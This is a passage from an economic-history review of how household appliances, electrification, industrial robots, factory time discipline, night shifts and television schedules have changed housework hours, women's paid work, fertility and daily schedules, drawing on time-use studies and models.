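A machine can also change who does the washing. A housewife's hours of washing are s × Q × h, where s is the share of the household's washing she does herself, Q is the number of loads and h is the hours each load takes. If she sends half the wash to a laundry, then buys a machine that halves the time per load and starts doing all of it at home, she works as long as before. The family has the same amount of clean clothes but no longer pays the laundry.

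Ramey derives a related condition from a model in which households combine machines with their own time. When appliances become cheaper, hours at home fall relative to hours of paid work only if machines easily replace a person's time (an elasticity of substitution above 1). If the elasticity is below 1, hours at home rise relative to paid work. The washing machines of the 1920s show how weak the substitution could be. Cowan describes how the housewife had to stand by to start and stop the machine, add soap and feed the clothes through a wringer. Ramey's data for the whole century suggest an elasticity of about 0.8, though she treats that regression as only suggestive. She argues that the theory is consistent with appliances spreading while hours of housework stay the same.

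### What replaced the saved time

Housewives' total hours of housework hardly changed between the 1920s and 1965, but the work itself did. Ramey's breakdown gives weekly hours for three groups, all in households averaging just over four people.

| | Farm housewives, 1920s | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and clearing up | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Care of clothing | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
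| Cleaning and care of the house | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Care of children and adults | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Housewives in 1965 spent less time on food and clothing than town housewives in the 1920s. Shopping, management and travel took up most of the time saved. The fall in clothing care is compatible with Cowan's finding that laundry hours stayed constant, because the category includes sewing and mending as well as washing and ironing. Much of the saving probably came from factory-made clothes rather than household appliances.

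#### Cleaner homes and better food

Time spent on cleaning barely changed, although vacuum cleaners had become common. People who once hauled their rugs outside to beat them twice a year began to vacuum every week, some of them every day. Many also moved from small apartments to houses. Cowan notes that new bathrooms spared people from carrying and heating water but gave them another room to keep spotless.

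The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, argues that new knowledge about disease raised these standards. In his model, households value health as well as comfort, but they can't know exactly how housework affects health, so they act on what they believe. In simplified form:

expected health = E + b × F(X, L),

where E is the surrounding environment, X is what the household buys, L is its hours of housework, and F is the best available science on how purchases and housework affect health. The weight b is zero if nobody suspects that a clean kitchen matters, and one if the household understands the effect correctly. It can exceed one, in which case people scrub more than their health requires. When b rises, housework rises, even if the household has the same income and tools as before. The discovery of vitamin C in the early 1930s gave families a reason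 to prepare more fresh fruit and vegetables in just this way.

According to the Wilson Quarterly's *The Housework Monster*, germ theory gained ground after 1865, and in the last two decades of the nineteenth century researchers identified a new disease-causing organism about every two years. Advice on hygiene and nutrition then reached households during the same decades as the appliances. Some evidence also suggests that what families knew made a difference. *Germ Theory at Home*, by Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Li, linked American households across censuses to see whether young children had survived. After germ theory spread, physicians' children were among those whose mortality fell most clearly.

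That result concerns deaths, though, not hours of cleaning. In *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, an essay prompted partly by claims about AI tools, the sociologist Allison Daminger says she knows of no proof that the spread of appliances and the rise in standards were causally connected. Both may have resulted from higher incomes.

British history shows that higher standards can increase the hours of housework without any new machines. *‘Elbow grease and yellow soap’* (Horrell and Humphries, 2026) estimates these hours by taking the part of the price of board and lodging that paid for women's labour and dividing it by a woman's daily wage. By this measure, keeping a semi-skilled worker fed and housed took 6 to 8 hours of labour a day in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. By the mid-nineteenth century it took 13 or more, because respectable people now expected laundry,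 heating, varied meals and a clean room. If the work had also become more skilled and therefore better paid, the later figure is nearer nine hours.

Accounts of individual women's days suggest that the increase in housework hours continued into the twentieth century, while most British homes still used their old technology. Horrell and Humphries attribute some of this to pressure from outside the home. Compulsory schooling exposed children's clothes and necks to inspection, and shift work meant cooking and heating bathwater at more hours of the day. Germ theory can't explain the whole British increase, because hours in their price-based series had already risen by 1850.

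#### Servants and laundries

In 1910, the United States had one domestic servant for about every 11 households. By 1920 it had one for every 17, and in the 1920s new limits on immigration cut the supply of servants further. General Electric advertised its vacuum cleaner in 1918 as better than a maid, since it would not quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages. In families that had employed a maid, the machine shifted work from the maid to the housewife, and the housewife's recorded hours rose.

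Ramey estimates that servants worked an average of eight hours a week per household in 1900, counting households without servants, and one hour by 1950. That seven-hour drop is large enough to hide a real saving from appliances. In the 1920s, a middle-class wife in Muncie, Indiana, told the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd that "my labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid".

But the loss of servants can't be the main reason that Vanek found no change. In one of the large USDA studies, 90 percent of rural households had no hired help, and the farm wives did about 52 hours of housework a week, the same as housewives in 1965. Something else must have filled the time that appliances saved in households like these.

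More people used commercial laundries than had live-in servants. According to Invention & Technology, steam laundries operated in virtually every urban neighbourhood by the 1920s and served both rich and poor households. With an electric washer, a family could stop paying for this service after a single purchase, because the housewife's labour cost no cash. When no-iron fabrics arrived in the early 1960s, people began washing at home the shirts and sheets they had previously sent out. Mokyr argues more generally that when a machine makes home production cheaper, households can take over work they used to pay for, if the home version is a close substitute for the bought one.

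#### Driving and shopping

Cars similarly shifted travel from sellers to customers. In the early twentieth century the iceman, the milkman, the grocer and the doctor came to the house. As more housewives learned to drive, businesses dropped their deliveries, especially during the Depression, and doctors found they earned more by staying in their offices. By 1930 the United States had about 26 million registered cars for 30 million households.

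In 1974, a time-use expert quoted by Cowan said that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. In Ramey's table, town housewives in 1965 spent six more hours on shopping, management, travel and other tasks than those in the 1920s. This was by far the largest increase in any category, and it offset most of the eight hours saved on food and clothes.

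Some of those hours came from changes that saved time elsewhere. A woman who buys bread and ready-made dresses doesn't have to bake or sew, but she has to go to the shops, and the household has more bills to pay. A diary that covered only the kitchen and the laundry room would record the time saved but leave out the extra time spent on shopping and bills.

#### Time with children

Care of children and adults took 1.3 more hours a week in 1965 than it did for town housewives in the 1920s, although the two groups had almost the same number of children. It took 4.6 more hours than it did for farm housewives in the 1920s. Childcare therefore partly explains why total housework hours stayed constant before 1965, but shopping and driving explain more.

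The real increase in care for healthy children may have been larger, because medicine had removed much of the work of nursing sick ones. Cowan thinks nursing may once have been the most time-consuming part of housework. Measles could keep a child in bed for a month, and pneumonia for six months, until vaccines and antibiotics made such long illnesses rare. The 1920s diaries probably missed much of this nursing, because the USDA asked women to record "seven days of a typical week", and a week spent nursing a sick child was not typical.

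*Time for the family* (Gershuny, 1997) reports that the time British parents spent looking after children had doubled since 1961. Mothers working full-time in 1995 spent more time on childcare than mothers without jobs had in 1961. Quicker cooking and cleaning may have freed some of this time, but a fall in housework alongside a rise in childcare does not prove that parents swapped one for the other.

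### Do people with appliances do less housework?

Vanek and her critics mostly compared housework across years, assuming that later households owned more machines. *Appliances and their impact* (Bittman, Rice and Wajcman, 2004) instead compared households with and without particular appliances, using Australia's 1997 time-use survey, which had collected both time diaries and a list of the appliances in each home. Women in homes with an appliance rarely did less unpaid work than women in homes without it, and with some appliances they did more. Appliances also did little to change how men and women divided the work.

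Jonathan Gershuny, a British time-use researcher, replied in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004) that differences between households are not the same as changes within them. People with a lot of housework have more reason to buy machines. Suppose a large family washes ten loads a week and a couple washes three. A load takes an hour by hand and 24 minutes by machine. If only the family owns a machine, it spends four hours a week on laundry, an hour more than the couple, even though the machine saves it six hours.

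Gershuny concedes that Bittman and colleagues knew of this problem but thinks they failed to avoid it. He is right that their comparison can't show what happens when a household buys an appliance. Showing that would take records of the same homes before and after the purchase, or some event that gave machines to certain households for reasons unrelated to their workload. The Australian results do count against the simpler claim that women in homes full of appliances have little housework to do.

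The American evidence from the 1920s has the same weakness. When Ramey added the share of women with electricity and plumbing to her equation, the estimated effect on hours was almost zero, but the standard error was 1.8 hours, so the data are compatible with a saving of up to about three and a half hours a week. In a 1943 study in small Mississippi towns, Black and white homemakers both did about 53 hours of housework a week, although most of the Black families had no running water in the house. Ramey attributes such cases to poor families having smaller homes, buying more ready-made food, and going without the clean clothes and rooms that better-off families could manage.

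### Which housework, and whose

Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, say they refute Vanek outright. Vanek used published tables, whereas they analysed original USDA diaries recovered from the US National Archives, along with more recent American diaries, and found a large fall in rural women's housework. Their study covers 85 years and extends roughly four decades past Vanek's comparison, so it includes the steep drop after 1965. Ramey broadly confirms Vanek for the years before 1965 but also finds a large fall afterwards.

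Even before 1965, the result depends on which tasks are counted. Most appliances were built for cooking, cleaning and care of clothes, often called core housework. In Ramey's figures, these chores took farm housewives 44.4 hours a week in the 1920s and town housewives 40.7. In 1965 they took housewives 32.9 hours, 26 percent less than the farm figure and 19 percent less than the town figure, although total household production in the same data is flat. Core housework is a reasonable measure of whether washing machines and stoves saved time on the work they were meant for, and it shows a saving. To find out whether housewives gained free time, one has to count shopping, driving and childcare too.

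Figures for men depend even more on how housework is defined. The Society Pages reports that American men did 16 minutes of core housework a day in 1965 and 40 minutes more by 2012. Men did about 96 minutes a day in 1965 by Ramey's broader measure, six times the core figure for that year.

Estimates also differ because they average the hours of different groups. Housewives' hours fell by about a quarter between 1900 and 2005. The hours of all prime-age women fell by more than a third, because many more of them had jobs by 2005. When men are included, the prime-age average fell by only an hour and a half a week. Hours per household fell by 38 percent, but the average household also had 44 percent fewer people.

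Average housework per person, counting children, rose by two hours a week between 1900 and 2005 because children became a smaller share of the population, even though adults did slightly less housework than before. Children do only about four hours of housework a week, and they fell from 40 percent of Americans in 1900 to 25 percent in 2005. With the age mix of 1900, the 2005 average would have been about 15.5 hours a week, nearly an hour less than in 1900.

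## Electrification, women's paid work and the division of labour

In 1900 about 5 percent of married American women had paid jobs, and by 1980 about half did. Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, argue that household appliances caused a large part of this change. Full-time housewives spent as much time on housework in 1965 as in the 1920s, but appliances may still have helped other women take jobs by letting them fit the housework into their evenings. Average hours of housework can't show whether appliances caused the change, because women who take jobs do less housework whatever machines they own. Comparisons of places that got electricity at different times give better evidence, and the effects they find on women's employment range from large to almost none.

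### A couple's two choices

Greenwood and colleagues model a married couple who decide whether to buy modern appliances and whether the wife takes a full-time job. They assume the husband always has a job and the wife does all the housework, so the model can't show husbands taking over any of it.

Each adult has 112 waking hours a week, which gives the couple 224. A job takes 40 hours. Housework takes 58 hours with the equipment of 1900 and 18 with modern appliances, and the couple has the rest as leisure. What they produce at home is

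n = min(d, ζh),

where d is their equipment, h is their hours of housework, and ζ is the amount of equipment that one hour of work keeps in use. Output depends on whichever is scarcer, so extra scrubbing can't replace a missing machine. Modern equipment yields eight times as much as the old, because the value of appliances per person grew eightfold between 1925 and 1980.

The couple cares about bought goods (m), home-produced goods (n) and leisure (l), and their satisfaction is

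0.33 ln m + 0.20 ln n + 0.47 ln l.

Greenwood and colleagues chose the weights to reproduce American employment and appliance spending in 1980. The logarithms mean that an extra dollar or hour is worth less to a couple that already has plenty. They also mean that an equal pay rise for both sexes leaves the wife's choice unchanged, because work pays better but the couple needs the money less, and the two effects cancel. Wives in the model therefore take jobs only if housework gets quicker or women's pay rises relative to men's. American women's pay rose from 48 percent of men's in 1900 to 59 percent in 1980.

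A simplified version of the model, with one period, no saving and free appliances, shows how the two changes interact. If the wife earns a fraction φ of her husband's pay, her job multiplies the couple's income by 1 + φ, which raises their satisfaction by 0.33 ln(1 + φ). It also reduces their leisure from L hours to L − 40, which lowers their satisfaction by 0.47 ln(L / (L − 40)). L is 126 with the old equipment and 166 with the new.

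| | Gain from her pay | Cost in lost leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and pay of 1900 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Equipment of 1900, pay of 1980 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Modern equipment, pay of 1900 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Modern equipment, pay of 1980 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

With the old equipment, the job isn't worth taking at either level of pay. Appliances alone make its benefits and drawbacks about equal, and better relative pay then makes it worth taking.

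In the full model, couples live through ten five-year periods, save, and wait to buy appliances until the price has fallen far enough, so the richest buy first. No wives have jobs in 1900. Appliances alone eventually raise the share with jobs to 28 percent, and the narrower pay gap alone raises it to 10 percent. Together they raise it to 51 percent, 13 points more than the sum of their separate effects. In a variant where couples can buy any amount of equipment and choose their hours freely, appliances account for slightly more than half of the observed rise.

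### Did appliances lead to jobs, or jobs to appliances?

These results depend on the 40-hour fall in housework, which Greenwood and colleagues took from Lebergott. Ramey's figures for cooking, cleaning and clothes imply that housewives in 1965 did only about eight hours less than town housewives in the 1920s. If nothing else changes, the wife in the simplified version then still loses 0.17 by taking a job, more than the 0.15 she gains at 1980 pay, so she stays at home.

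But Ramey's figure describes women without jobs, who could spend the time they saved on more housework. For a woman considering a job, the relevant figure is the least housework her family can get by with. Vanek estimated that in 1965–66 mothers with jobs did about 26 hours of housework a week and mothers without jobs about 55, as quoted in a 2001 draft of Greenwood and colleagues' paper.

Machines could save a great deal of time on individual tasks. In 1945–46 the American rural electrification agency timed 12 farm wives as they did laundry with and without electrical equipment. One of them, Mrs Verett, took eight and a half hours to wash and iron a 38-pound load the old way, and under two and a half hours with an electric washer, dryer and iron.

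The 2001 draft also reports that American states with $1,000 more in appliances per family had about 4 percentage points more women in the labour force. However, it measures women's employment in 1950 and appliance sales from 1946 to 1957, so many of the appliances were bought after employment was measured. Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation* uses American county data to argue that jobs led to appliances, since working women had more money and less time. Counties where domestic help became scarcer also adopted more appliances. Causation could run in both directions at once, and a simple correlation can't separate the two effects.

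### What happened when the grid arrived

Comparing places that electricity reached at different dates helps researchers judge whether it caused changes in women's work. *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity* (Vidart, 2024) studies the United States between 1880 and 1940, combining newly digitised data on early electrification with census records that track individuals. After electrification, young women's employment rose more if they had been required to stay in school longer, while older women's employment did not rise. Vidart attributes this to changes in the workplace rather than the home, arguing that electricity raised the pay for work that needed education more than physical strength, and that educated women could do this work. A model based on this mechanism explains one quarter of the rise in women's participation in paid work over the period.

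That pattern fits poorly with the appliance account, since older wives presumably had more housework to save than young single women. But it doesn't refute the account, because many employers refused to hire married women before the Second World War, so older wives may have been unable to find paid work even when they had time for it. Most of the rise that Greenwood and colleagues set out to explain also came after 1940, so Vidart's estimate of a quarter and their estimate of a half cover largely different decades.

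Lewis and Severnini (2017), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, studied the spread of the power grid to American farms between 1930 and 1960, by which time nearly all had electricity. In the short run, counties that gained access had more farm employment, a larger farm population and higher rural property values, but the rest of the local economy changed little. A farm wife who saved six hours on the laundry in 1940 would therefore have found few new jobs in town. Over the following decades, counties that gained access early grew faster, and daughters may have gained more than their mothers. Household electrification in the United States had no immediate effect on women's employment, but teenage girls in electrified areas attended school more, and women who had grown up in modern homes were more likely to work as adults.

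In South Africa the effect was faster. The national utility connected about 470,000 households between 1993 and 2003. It did not reach communities in random order, so *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (Dinkelman 2010) used the slope of the land as an instrumental variable. Slope affects who gets electricity, because power lines are cheaper to build on flat ground, but it should not otherwise affect employment. Women's employment rose significantly within five years, and both men and women appeared to work more hours. Dinkelman's 2008 draft, not the published paper, put the rise in women's employment at 13.5 percentage points.

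The method fails if flat land helps people find work in other ways. Bensch, Gotz and Peters reran the analysis in *Effects of rural electrification on employment* and found that slope also predicted employment in areas without electricity, where it should have made no difference. Electrification may still have drawn South African women into work, but the size of the effect is in serious doubt.

A randomised trial in rural Kenya avoids this problem. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram randomly chose which households to offer a subsidised connection, so households with and without an offer should otherwise have been alike. They found no economically meaningful effects soon after connection. The trial has the cleanest design of the four, but it covers only the first few years. Auth, in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*, argues that this is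 too early to judge, given how electricity changed the rural United States over a longer period.

### Appliances, jobs and schooling

Differences in how people used their connections explain some of the disagreement. Masselus (2024) returned to 41 Rwandan communities up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half of the households were still unconnected. People used few appliances and little electricity, and neither had increased over time. Electric light gives a household more usable time in the evening, but laundry takes as long as before if it is still done by hand. More years on the grid will not change that if nobody buys a washing machine, which is one reason to doubt that Kenya or Rwanda must eventually follow the American path.

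Local employers also matter. Using differences in hydroelectric potential, *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (2020) estimates that electrification raised the share of machine operatives in the average American county by 3.5 percentage points between 1910 and 1940 and lowered the share of farmers by 2.9 points. Electricity there created jobs while it was changing homes. A programme that connects only village houses creates far fewer jobs. Schooling affects who can take the new jobs, as Vidart's results show. In *Energy and rural households well-being* (2023), Saurel and Tritah review the evidence and likewise treat the labour market and education as the main channels through which rural households benefit.

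Wages help to tell the two explanations apart. Women's wages should fall if appliances free more women to compete for the same jobs, and rise if employers need more women. Dinkelman found that women's wages fell as their employment rose, which fits the first explanation, while in Vidart's account educated women's pay rose, which fits the second. Both mechanisms may therefore be real, with the first dominating in rural South Africa around 2000 and the second in American towns before 1940.

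Where appliances do increase women's paid work, the effect can be smaller than in the model of Greenwood and colleagues. Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez (2025) studied Peru between 1981 and 2017, when the price of imported appliances fell and more women entered the labour force. In their model, cheaper appliances account for one-tenth of the rise in women's participation.

### The effect on births

If appliances save time at home, a couple could use that time to raise another child instead of earning a second wage. American women had an average of 3.8 children in 1900 and 2.3 in 1940. During the baby boom, the average rose by about 1.3 over the next twenty years. Greenwood and other co-authors proposed that household technology had caused the boom. *Revisiting the Link Between Electrification and Fertility* (Vidart, 2024) describes their model. In it, rising wages increased the earnings lost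 to raising children and so reduced births over the long run, until a burst of household productivity from 1940 cut the time that children required.

Bailey and Collins (2009) tested whether advances in household technology caused the baby boom and found evidence against it in every test. Household technology had advanced rapidly for decades before 1940 while births fell. Between 1940 and 1960, American counties with more appliances and electricity had fewer births, and so did counties where these were spreading faster. Women who had access to electricity as young adults had fewer children over their lifetimes. The Amish, a religious community that strictly limits modern household technology, had a large baby boom at the same time as everyone else.

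The Amish case shows that a baby boom could happen without appliances, though appliances may still have contributed elsewhere. The county comparisons are correlations, and differences in wealth or urbanization might explain them. Still, the theory predicts more births where appliances spread fastest, and the opposite happened.

Vidart suggests that the net effect on births is hard to find because electricity had two opposing effects. It reduced the time children take, which encourages births, but it also raised women's wages, so leaving a job meant losing more income. To separate the two, Vidart compared women who already had children in 1910, few of whom were likely to take a job, with women who had none. Vidart also compared places where household electricity was expensive, and people bought fewer appliances, with places where it was cheap. In the model based on these comparisons, electrification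 explains 3.1 percent of the fall in births between 1900 and 1940, or about 0.05 children per woman, and births would have risen slightly if electricity had only saved time at home. Lewis (2018), in *Infant Health, Women's Fertility, and Rural Electrification in the United States, 1930–1960*, also found little effect on births in rural areas, although infant deaths fell substantially.

### Industrial robots and the breadwinner norm

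All these accounts assume that when a woman's earning power rises relative to her husband's, she does more paid work. Costanzo (2026), in *Industrial Automation and Intra-Household Labor Supply*, found the reverse in the United States. Industrial robots mostly replace manual tasks that men used to do. In Costanzo's data, one more robot per 1,000 workers narrowed the pay gap and lowered men's wages by about 6 percent over three years, though by much less over seven. Standard theory predicts that wives would then do more paid work, because their time was worth relatively more and the family had lost income.

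Costanzo studied couples with a child aged ten or under, using the American Time Use Survey, which collects a one-day diary from each respondent. Costanzo calculated each local area's exposure to robots from the industries it had in 1990 and the number of robots those industries later installed nationwide. Because local conditions might affect both robot adoption and family life, Costanzo predicted American exposure from robot adoption in five European countries. The table shows the estimated effect, in minutes a day, of one more robot per 1,000 workers when both partners have jobs.

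| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | −15 | +18 |
| Childcare | +8 | −1 |
| Leisure | +11 | −12 |

Costanzo's explanation is that couples follow a "breadwinner" norm and feel uncomfortable when the wife earns as much as her husband or more. On this account, robots push more couples towards equal earnings, and some respond by restoring the old gap. Three results support this. The effects were close to zero among people without partners. In the diaries, women's paid work rises with their share of the couple's combined wage until that share reaches about half, then falls. Women's paid work also fell by about 40 minutes a day per robot in areas with many members of conservative churches, compared with 14 minutes elsewhere, although the difference is only significant at the 10 percent level. Men's response was similar in both kinds of area.

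To measure the norm, Costanzo built a model in which couples discount the wife's earnings. If s is her hourly wage divided by the sum of both partners' wages, each dollar she earns counts as

exp(−7.27 × s^4.19)

dollars. That is 95 cents when her share is 30 percent, 67 cents when the two wages are equal, and 43 cents when her share is 60 percent. If the couple's combined wage stays fixed, an hour of her work is worth most to them when her share is about 44 percent. Beyond that, a rise in her relative pay makes her job less attractive. With these values, the norm doubles the gap between men's and women's paid hours. The model fits men's employment better with the norm than without it, but it fits women's employment worse, predicting that 57 percent have jobs when 68 percent do. Without the norm it predicts 72 percent.

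The effects may also be smaller than Costanzo reports. Costanzo multiplies the estimates by the standard deviation of exposure, about four robots, and concludes that women's paid work falls by roughly an hour a day, when women in the full sample averaged only 132 minutes. But that standard deviation includes permanent differences between areas, which the analysis removes, so a typical change in exposure within one area is probably smaller. Women's reports of their usual hours also suggest a smaller effect, a fall of 1.0 to 1.3 hours a week per robot. The diary estimates imply a fall of about two hours a week, since diaries cover weekends as well as working days.

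When Costanzo accounts for competition from Chinese imports, which hit many of the same areas, the increase in childcare shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. The fall in paid work among women in two-earner couples also loses statistical significance, though its estimated size hardly changes. With stricter standard errors, the women's results mostly hold, but men's longer hours remain significant only in two-earner couples. The direction of the change in women's work is therefore fairly credible, but its size and the move into childcare are much less certain.

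### When a technology changes who does the work

Long before robots, norms also affected how families used a household machine. The sewing machine entered factories and homes in the same decades, so its effects in the two settings can be compared. *Liberation Technology?* (Ager and Coluccia, 2026) compares them across 302 Massachusetts towns. It measures factory exposure by how many people in 1860 worked in industries that would later adopt the machine, and household exposure by the year the first sewing-machine shop opened. It also follows about 100,000 women through the censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880.

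In towns with more exposed industries, girls from poorer families became more likely to take jobs as they grew up, and less likely to marry. Factory machines had almost no effect on wealthier women. The opening of a shop also drew poorer women into paid work, but wealthier women did less of it, married more and had more children. Ager and Coluccia attribute the difference between poorer and wealthier women to the stigma that paid work carried for middle- and upper-class women, who had few office jobs open to them. Towns with shops also had more and larger women's clubs, particularly where more women were well off, so some of the saved time may have gone into clubs.

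So the same machine, saving the same hours of needlework, moved some women into employment and others out of it. A household technology changes how a chore is done as soon as someone uses it, but it changes who earns the family's money only if the person it relieves can find a job she is qualified for, the pay is worth the lost time, and the family accepts the arrangement. These conditions became more common in American towns during the twentieth century. In much of rural Kenya and Rwanda, people still do not own the machines.

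Appliances alone do not seem to shift housework from wives to husbands. Ramey estimates that men's housework rose by 13 hours a week over the twentieth century, but none of these studies shows that electrification caused the rise. In the Australian comparison, appliances did little to change how couples divided the work. A machine that makes laundry quick removes one reason for the husband to help with it, and an AI agent that does part of a family's planning could likewise give him less reason to share in it. Diaries kept by both partners could show whether this happens, especially if the survey also recorded each partner's earnings.

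## Night shifts, television and the internet

Night shifts and television schedules change when people do things, and therefore how many hours they share, whereas a washing machine changes how long a chore takes. Suppose two partners both work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and sleep from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. They have eight hours a day when both are awake and off work. If one of them moves to a shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and sleeps from 7 a.m. to 3 p.m., they share only five of those hours and are never asleep at the same time.

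### Factory time and the working year

In *Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism* (1967), the historian E. P. Thompson argued that English employers had to teach their workers a new sense of time. Before the factories, most people worked until a task was done and drew no sharp line between work and the rest of life. A Yorkshire weaver who could weave nearly nine yards of cloth on a rainy day wove less than three on 21 January 1783, because his cow had just calved.

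Many artisans also kept "Saint Monday", taking the day off after Sunday and making up for it later in the week. Among the Staffordshire potters of the 1830s and 1840s, the men spent much of Monday and Tuesday drinking while the women and children worked short days. Everyone then worked fourteen or even sixteen hours a day until Saturday. Irregular work gave freedom mainly to the people who controlled it. The children had to keep the men's hours because they prepared the clay handles the men needed.

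Once an employer pays by the hour instead of by the piece, idle minutes cost money. The Crowley ironworks had a rule book of more than 100,000 words by about 1700. Thompson quotes its orders for a "monitor" to record each day worker's arrival and departure to the minute, and to subtract time spent smoking, singing or reading the news. Crowley suspected his clerks of using fast and slow clocks to shorten the day, so only the monitor's clock counted. Machines later made punctuality even more important, because people who tend connected machines have to work at the same time.

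Thompson's evidence came largely from rhymes, sermons, diaries and rule books, which can't show how much people worked on average. Voth (1998), in *Time and Work in Eighteenth-Century London*, estimated this from testimony at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where witnesses often said what they had been doing when a crime took place. Since crimes happened at all hours and in all seasons, these accounts resemble answers to a modern survey that asks people what they were doing at a random hour. Voth read 7,650 cases and collected just over 2,000 observations.

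| | 1749–63 | 1799–1803 |
|---|---|---|
| Working day, hours | 11 | 11 |
| Odds of being at work on Mondays, relative to other days | 0.59 | 0.81 (not significant) |
| Odds of being at work on holy days, relative to other days | 0.53 | 1.34 (not significant) |
| Working days a year | 208 | 306 |
| Working hours a year | 2,288 | 3,366 |

The working day hardly changed, but Londoners lost Mondays and holy days, which many of them had taken off together. The yearly totals are rough. The figure of 208 working days assumes that nobody worked on Mondays or on any of 53 holy days, but the odds show only that fewer people worked then. When Voth instead assumes that 30 percent of people worked on those days, annual working hours still rise by 907.

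Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, added witnesses from northern England and a more direct method. If 41.5 percent of witnesses are at work at a given waking moment, and people are awake for about 17 hours a day, they work

0.415 × 17 × 365 ≈ 2,575 hours a year.

By this method, annual working hours rose from 2,576 in 1760 to 3,356 in 1830. The 95 percent interval for the increase runs from 138 to 1,422 hours, so an increase is likely but its size is very uncertain. The method also probably overcounts people at work, because shopkeepers are likely to witness thefts from their shops. This would inflate the estimated hours in every period more than it would distort the increase.

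Most of Voth's witnesses were men, and women's hours seem to have changed less. In the Old Bailey records, there is no sign that London women took Mondays off even in the 1750s, and their paid hours rose only 3 to 10 percent by 1830.

Thompson was right that men came to work longer and more regularly, but factories explain less of this change than his account suggests. Saint Monday, the custom of taking Mondays off, had nearly vanished by 1800 among the Londoners Voth studied, even though London had few large mills. In his data, hours rose in trade and services and not in manufacturing, but the manufacturing figures rest on only 56 witnesses for the first period and 68 for the last. Elsewhere the custom survived alongside heavy machinery. In Sheffield, where cutlers had kept Saint Monday for centuries, the large steelworks still used Mondays for repairs in 1874.

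### Machines that run all night

An expensive machine costs its owner nearly as much standing still as running, which gives the owner a reason to run it at night. In an invented example, a mill has fixed costs of $120 a day, and its workers cost $8 an hour by day and $10 by night. If it runs for twelve hours, each hour costs

(120 + 12 × 8) / 12 = $18.

If it runs for twenty-four, each hour costs

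(120 + 12 × 8 + 12 × 10) / 24 = $14.

A workshop with the same wages but fixed costs of only $12 a day would close at night, because staying open would raise its cost from $9 an hour to $9.50.

*Night work in industry*, an American survey from the 1920s, gives similar reasons why some plants ran continuously. These plants had high overheads, were expensive to stop and start, used a process that could not be interrupted, or provided a public service. Most of their employees still worked by day. The survey found that 16.6 percent of employees worked at night in plants where crews took turns on the night shift, and about 8 percent in plants with fixed shifts.

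Night crews also tended to produce less than day crews, and at lower quality. According to *Night work in industry*, supervision was weaker at night, workers expected an easier pace, and precise work suffered under artificial light. Better lamps removed only part of this disadvantage, which may help explain why the North Carolina cotton mills that switched to electricity did not start running at night. Night work also predated electricity, since Richard Arkwright's cotton mills ran continuous twelve-hour shifts in the 1780s. Electric light made night work easier in places where costly machines already made it profitable.

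The first laws against night work covered the people thought least able to refuse it. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned it for under-18s in most textile mills, and an act of 1844 extended the ban to women. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, treats these acts and the relay system of day and night shifts as parts of one struggle over the length of the working day. Competition helps explain why the change required a law. A mill owner who chose to close at night would have had higher costs than a neighbour who stayed open, but a ban put both in the same position. The same problem arose between countries, and in 1906 a group of European states agreed at Bern to ban industrial night work for women. Such bans protected women from night work but also shut them out of some jobs.

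Factories could limit workers' hours and still run all night. Many American steelworks ran around the clock with two crews, each working twelve hours. *The Twelve-Hour Shift in Industry* (1922) collected engineers' evidence on replacing this system, and President Harding wrote in its foreword that the change was possible without economic or financial disturbance. The steel companies began moving to three eight-hour crews the next year. That gave workers four more hours a day away from the mill, but some still had to work nights.

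### Television schedules and bedtimes

Watching television is voluntary, so its schedule should have less power over people than a factory's. Szalai's surveys in the mid-1960s allow a comparison between people with and without television, because many households in the twelve countries still had no set. The sociologist John Robinson analysed the survey diaries and found that people with a set spent less time on radio, books, the cinema and visits than people without one, and slept a little less. As with household appliances, owners may have differed from non-owners before they bought a set. The total time spent on each activity also doesn't show whether television changed when people went to bed.

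Hamermesh, Myers and Pocock (2006), in *Time Zones as Cues for Coordination*, used American television schedules to find out. Networks show their evening programmes an hour earlier by the clock in the Central and Mountain time zones than on the two coasts. This practice dates from live radio in the late 1920s, when one performance served both the Eastern and Central zones and so reached Central listeners an hour earlier by their clocks. It was therefore not chosen to suit viewers' present-day bedtimes.

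Hamermesh and colleagues used diaries from the American Time Use Survey for 2003 and 2004. For each of the day's 96 quarter-hours, they estimated how the chance of sleeping, working or watching television depended on the television schedule, the time zone and the times of sunrise and sunset. The table gives some weekday results in percentage points.

| | Asleep at 7 a.m. | At work at 8 a.m. | Watching television at 11 p.m. |
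|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier television schedule | −3.9 | +3.5 | −5.2 |
| One time zone further west | −1.6 | +0.7 (not significant) | −1.3 |
| Sunrise one hour later | +0.7 (not significant) | −0.5 (not significant) | +0.5 (not significant) |

About 34 percent of people in the Eastern zone are still asleep at 7 a.m., so a difference of 3.9 points is sizeable. Moving the television schedule by an hour had a larger effect than moving sunrise by the same amount.

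The states with early television make up the middle of the country, where people may rise earlier for reasons other than television. The adjustments for age, education, family and type of job may miss some of those reasons, which weakens the comparison. But they don't explain the evening pattern as easily. The gap in sleep between the middle and the coasts starts to widen sharply at 10 p.m., when prime time ends in the middle, and peaks at 11 p.m., when it ends on the coasts.

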